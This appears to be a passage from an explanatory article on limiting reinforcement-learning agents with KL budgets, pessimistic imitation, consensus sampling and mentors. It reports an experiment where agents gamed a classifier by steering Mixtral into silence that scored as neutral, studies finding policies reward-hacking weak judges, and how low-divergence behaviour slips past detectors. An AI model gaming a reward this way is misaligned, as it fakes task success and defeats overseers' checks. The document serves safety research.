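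A fixed penalty per token was hard to tune. A successful agent ignored a low penalty, and a high one kept the agent from learning to earn much reward. So the researchers built the limit into the agent's network, with a total budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation. They trained three agents with 20 nats and four with 10, then discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others.

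The agents learned to say nothing. The student then tended to stay silent too, and the classifier scored an empty reply as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. Agents with 20 nats also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more replies into each conversation. Both the 10-nat and 20-nat agents used most of their allowance on the first few lines, after which staying silent took little more of it. With 10 nats, the agents couldn't reliably keep the conversation silent.

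Cohen and colleagues had another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compare transcripts. The table gives the share of comparisons won by the less optimised of the two.

| Comparison | Better | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Original Mixtral against 10-nat agents | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Original Mixtral against 20-nat agents | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10-nat agents against 20-nat agents | 82.3% | 85.7% |

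The researchers also retrained the agents on conversations twice as long with the same total budgets, which halved the allowed divergence per token. The longer conversations left more time after the switch, and the share of empty lines stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with 20.

Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 recorded conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers with silence. If they are right, the 10-nat agents were further from the people who wrote the training text than from Mixtral. But their estimate is a guess, and Mixtral's training text may well include blank templates and broken transcripts.

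The experiment shows how easily an agent can switch a real language model to a simple pattern and keep it there. It did not test whether near-optimal policies are simple because they are near-optimal, since silence is simple under any reward and happened to earn a lot under this one.

It also shows that detecting unusual behaviour is not enough if the limit is loose. An agent that uses its full 10 nats has average log-odds of −10 over a whole transcript, which corresponds to a D of about 0.00005. An ideal discriminator could easily have picked out such transcripts, and a filter could have blocked them. But the same divergence is only 0.04 nats per token when spread over 256 tokens.

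A forum commenter suggested comparing summaries of the text as well as its tokens, since a silent lesson would look strange in summary. The divergence between summaries can't exceed the divergence between full texts, so this approach would need a tighter limit for the summaries or a more accurate reference.

### Other evidence on KL penalties

Real imitation models can also fail in the opposite way, by being too confident in new situations. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) studied neural networks that imitate demonstrations of physical tasks, such as opening a door with a robot hand. Each network predicted an average action and a spread around it, but the spread shrank almost to zero away from the demonstrations, where it should have grown.

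If two normal distributions have the same standard deviation σ and their averages differ by m, their KL divergence is m²/(2σ²). With a difference of 0.2, it is 2 nats when σ is 0.1 and 200 nats when σ is 0.01. An overconfident imitation model, with too small a σ, would therefore heavily penalise the agent for departing from a poor guess where it needs to do something else. Rudner and colleagues fixed this with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows away from the data. But this also makes the imitation model more like the one in the theorem, which cannot rule out unfamiliar behaviour.

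Recent results for language models are mixed. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a weak judge's scores, with penalty weights from 0 to 0.1. According to a stronger judge, the policies hacked the reward to a similar extent at every weight.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports better results with a KL penalty. Training with the penalty raised the win rate against reference answers from 12.8% to 16.9% for a model with 0.5 billion parameters, from 20.6% to 27.6% for one with 1.5 billion, and from 26.3% to 52.8% for one with 3 billion. These gains are measured against the starting model, so they include the benefit of training on the reward. Gradient regularisation, which discourages steep gradients during training, did even better without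 a KL penalty.

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) instead trains the reward model to avoid overestimating reward. Policies trained with this model did better without a KL penalty than with one, while policies trained with an ordinary reward model did much better with the penalty.

These tests measured how good the answers were overall. None checked whether a policy would switch to an unsafe strategy after an unprecedented event, so they neither confirm nor refute the theorem.

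### Pessimistic imitation

Cohen and colleagues propose changing the imitation model so that its uncertainty no longer allows unusual actions. They use an imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), which keeps several models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model gives it. These minimums usually add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose.

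Suppose three plausible models of a driver disagree slightly about what to do at a crossing.

| | Slow down | Hold speed | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | |
| Model 2 | 0.80 | 0.20 | |
| Model 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | |
| Plain average | 0.883 | 0.117 | 0 |
| Pessimistic imitator | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

If model 1 is correct, the car slows down 93.5% of the time once the driver's own answers are included, compared with 90% for the driver alone.

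A model counts as plausible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every model ranked above it. With weights of 0.6, 0.3, 0.09 and 0.01 and α = 0.05, the imitator keeps all but the last.

The guarantee is short to prove. If the correct model of the demonstrator is among the plausible ones, the minimum can't exceed the demonstrator's true probability for any action. Therefore

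KL(agent ‖ pessimistic imitator) ≥ KL(agent ‖ demonstrator),

and a budget for the left side also limits the right. If the demonstrator would never do something, the imitator gives it zero probability, and an agent with a finite budget can't do it for any reward. A strange hypothesis about what happens after a flood can lower an action's probability but never raise it, so all it can do is make the imitator ask for help more often.

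The correct model stays in the plausible set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior weight. If w is one in a million and α is one in 100 million, that probability is at least 99%.

### The cost of asking for help

An agent limited by a pessimistic imitator sometimes has to stop and ask. At the crossing, an agent that never asked would use up at least −log 0.85, or 0.16 nats, on each decision, so a 10-nat budget would last for at most 61 such decisions. If the models had no possible actions in common, a single decision would use up an infinite number of nats.

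Requests become rarer with experience, but they may never stop. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the sum over all time of the cubed request probabilities has a finite expected value. A request probability of t^(−0.4) at step t would satisfy this condition, but would still lead to about 6,600 requests in the first million steps, and more would always follow.

The bound on that total is also very large. It is A × α^(−3) × (24/w + 12), where A is the number of available actions. With two actions, w = 0.001 and α = 0.00001, the bound is about 5 × 10^19. A car making ten decisions a second could ask for help with every decision for 150 billion years without exceeding it.

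Results in practice may be much better than the bound. In a toy example, an imitator learned to choose restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency, starting with about half a million possible models of the human agent. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help about 487 times per run on average. That is about 4% of the roughly 12,300 steps per run that involved a client. No client quit. But one of the half-million models matched the human agent exactly, which is unlikely with a real person.

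Choosing α is also difficult because it should be well below the prior weight of the correct model, and designers don't know that weight. As with DAgger, the demonstrator has to remain available.

The biggest obstacle is computation. When Cohen and colleagues presented the remedy at a conference in July 2025, they had no tractable way to approximate it, so they couldn't test it on a language model. They consider an ensemble a possible step, but are reluctant to endorse one where catastrophes could happen unless there is a strong argument that it covers every relevant explanation of the data.

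### Objections about capability

In the forum discussion, one commenter objected that the plan works only until people want an AI system to do something they couldn't do themselves. The commenter thought a superhuman system would need a more direct definition of good and bad.

A reply pointed out that rewards have to extrapolate too. If designers can predict what a reward will favour in a new situation, they can probably predict normal behaviour there too. It added that normal behaviour isn't necessarily safe.

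The counterargument was that rewards generalise further than behaviour. People can sensibly reward a win at chess, a safe arrival or a cure for malaria, even if they would never have taken the steps towards it. This is convincing for chess, where a strange move harms nobody and the result is easy to check, but less so for malaria, where an unfamiliar step might cure the disease and also do serious damage that the reward doesn't account for.

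Asking for help doesn't remove the limit on capability, because the demonstrator chooses the next action instead of judging the agent's proposal. That action can only be as good as the demonstrator's ability allows. Cohen and colleagues accept that their method may hold back superhuman intelligence. They aim for performance that is decently superhuman and not catastrophic, which seems possible if the agent combines many ordinary human actions unusually well.

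### Consensus sampling

A method that designers can run today comes close to pessimistic imitation. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, combine k models that can each state the probability of any output. The algorithm picks a model at random and samples an output from it. It accepts the output with probability

(average of the s lowest probabilities) / (average of all k probabilities),

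where s is the number of models that the designers assume are safe. The algorithm doesn't need to know which ones they are. If it rejects R outputs in a row, it abstains.

With the three models of the driver, s = 1 and R = 1, this gives probabilities of 0.80 for slowing down, 0.05 for holding speed and 0.15 for abstaining, the same as the pessimistic imitator. A second attempt lowers the probability of abstaining to 0.0225 but raises the probability of holding speed to 0.0575. In general, the risk of an unsafe output is at most R times the average risk of the safest s models.

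Longer outputs give the models more chances to differ. If the car made 20 independent choices like this one and the algorithm evaluated them as a single output, the three models would overlap by only about 28%. With one attempt, the algorithm would then abstain 72% of the time. Allowing five attempts would reduce this to 19% but make the limit on risk five times as high.

Kalai and colleagues note that even harmless language models may overlap very little, and that risk can build up over repeated use. Consensus sampling also gives no protection if every model is unsafe for a given prompt, as might happen in a situation absent from all their training data. Cui, Fu and colleagues find in *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* that the method relies on abstaining often, which makes it less useful, and that it becomes highly vulnerable when an attacker manipulates the unsafe models.

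Kalai and colleagues didn't use their method to limit a reward-seeking agent. The result of doing so would probably depend on whether the models were independent enough for at least one to exclude the harmful act.

### Mentors instead of an imitation model

Other recent proposals keep the requests for help but drop the imitation model. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) study agents that can make mistakes they can't undo. Their agent asks a mentor for help and applies the answers to similar situations. They prove that its total shortfall in reward and its number of requests both grow more slowly than time, so the average of each per step shrinks towards zero.

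*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) makes the agent itself wary of novelty. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's model of the world allows for a reward as low as −L. Long experience of good rewards makes that loss seem unlikely in familiar conditions, but not in new ones. Suppose L is 1,000 and the agent assigns an unfamiliar plan a 1% chance of that loss. The plan's expected reward is then about −9, even if it otherwise earns the maximum. A trusted mentor takes over whenever the best available plan has an expected reward of −1 or less.

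Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the reward-maximising part of the agent never triggers a sufficiently simple kind of event before a mentor has triggered it. This directly addresses the weakness in the original theorem, which was that the agent could exploit simple unprecedented events. The mentor only has to know a safe action and needn't recognise every dangerous one.

The proof still assumes an idealised Bayesian agent that nobody can build, and the mentor has to be in control much of the time. To learn from the mentor, the agent also hands over control at random, with probability t^(−1/3) at step t, for stretches that slowly get longer. With a discount factor of 0.99, the mentor would still be driving about 70% of the time after a million steps, and about 26% of the time after a billion steps, or about three years of continuous driving.
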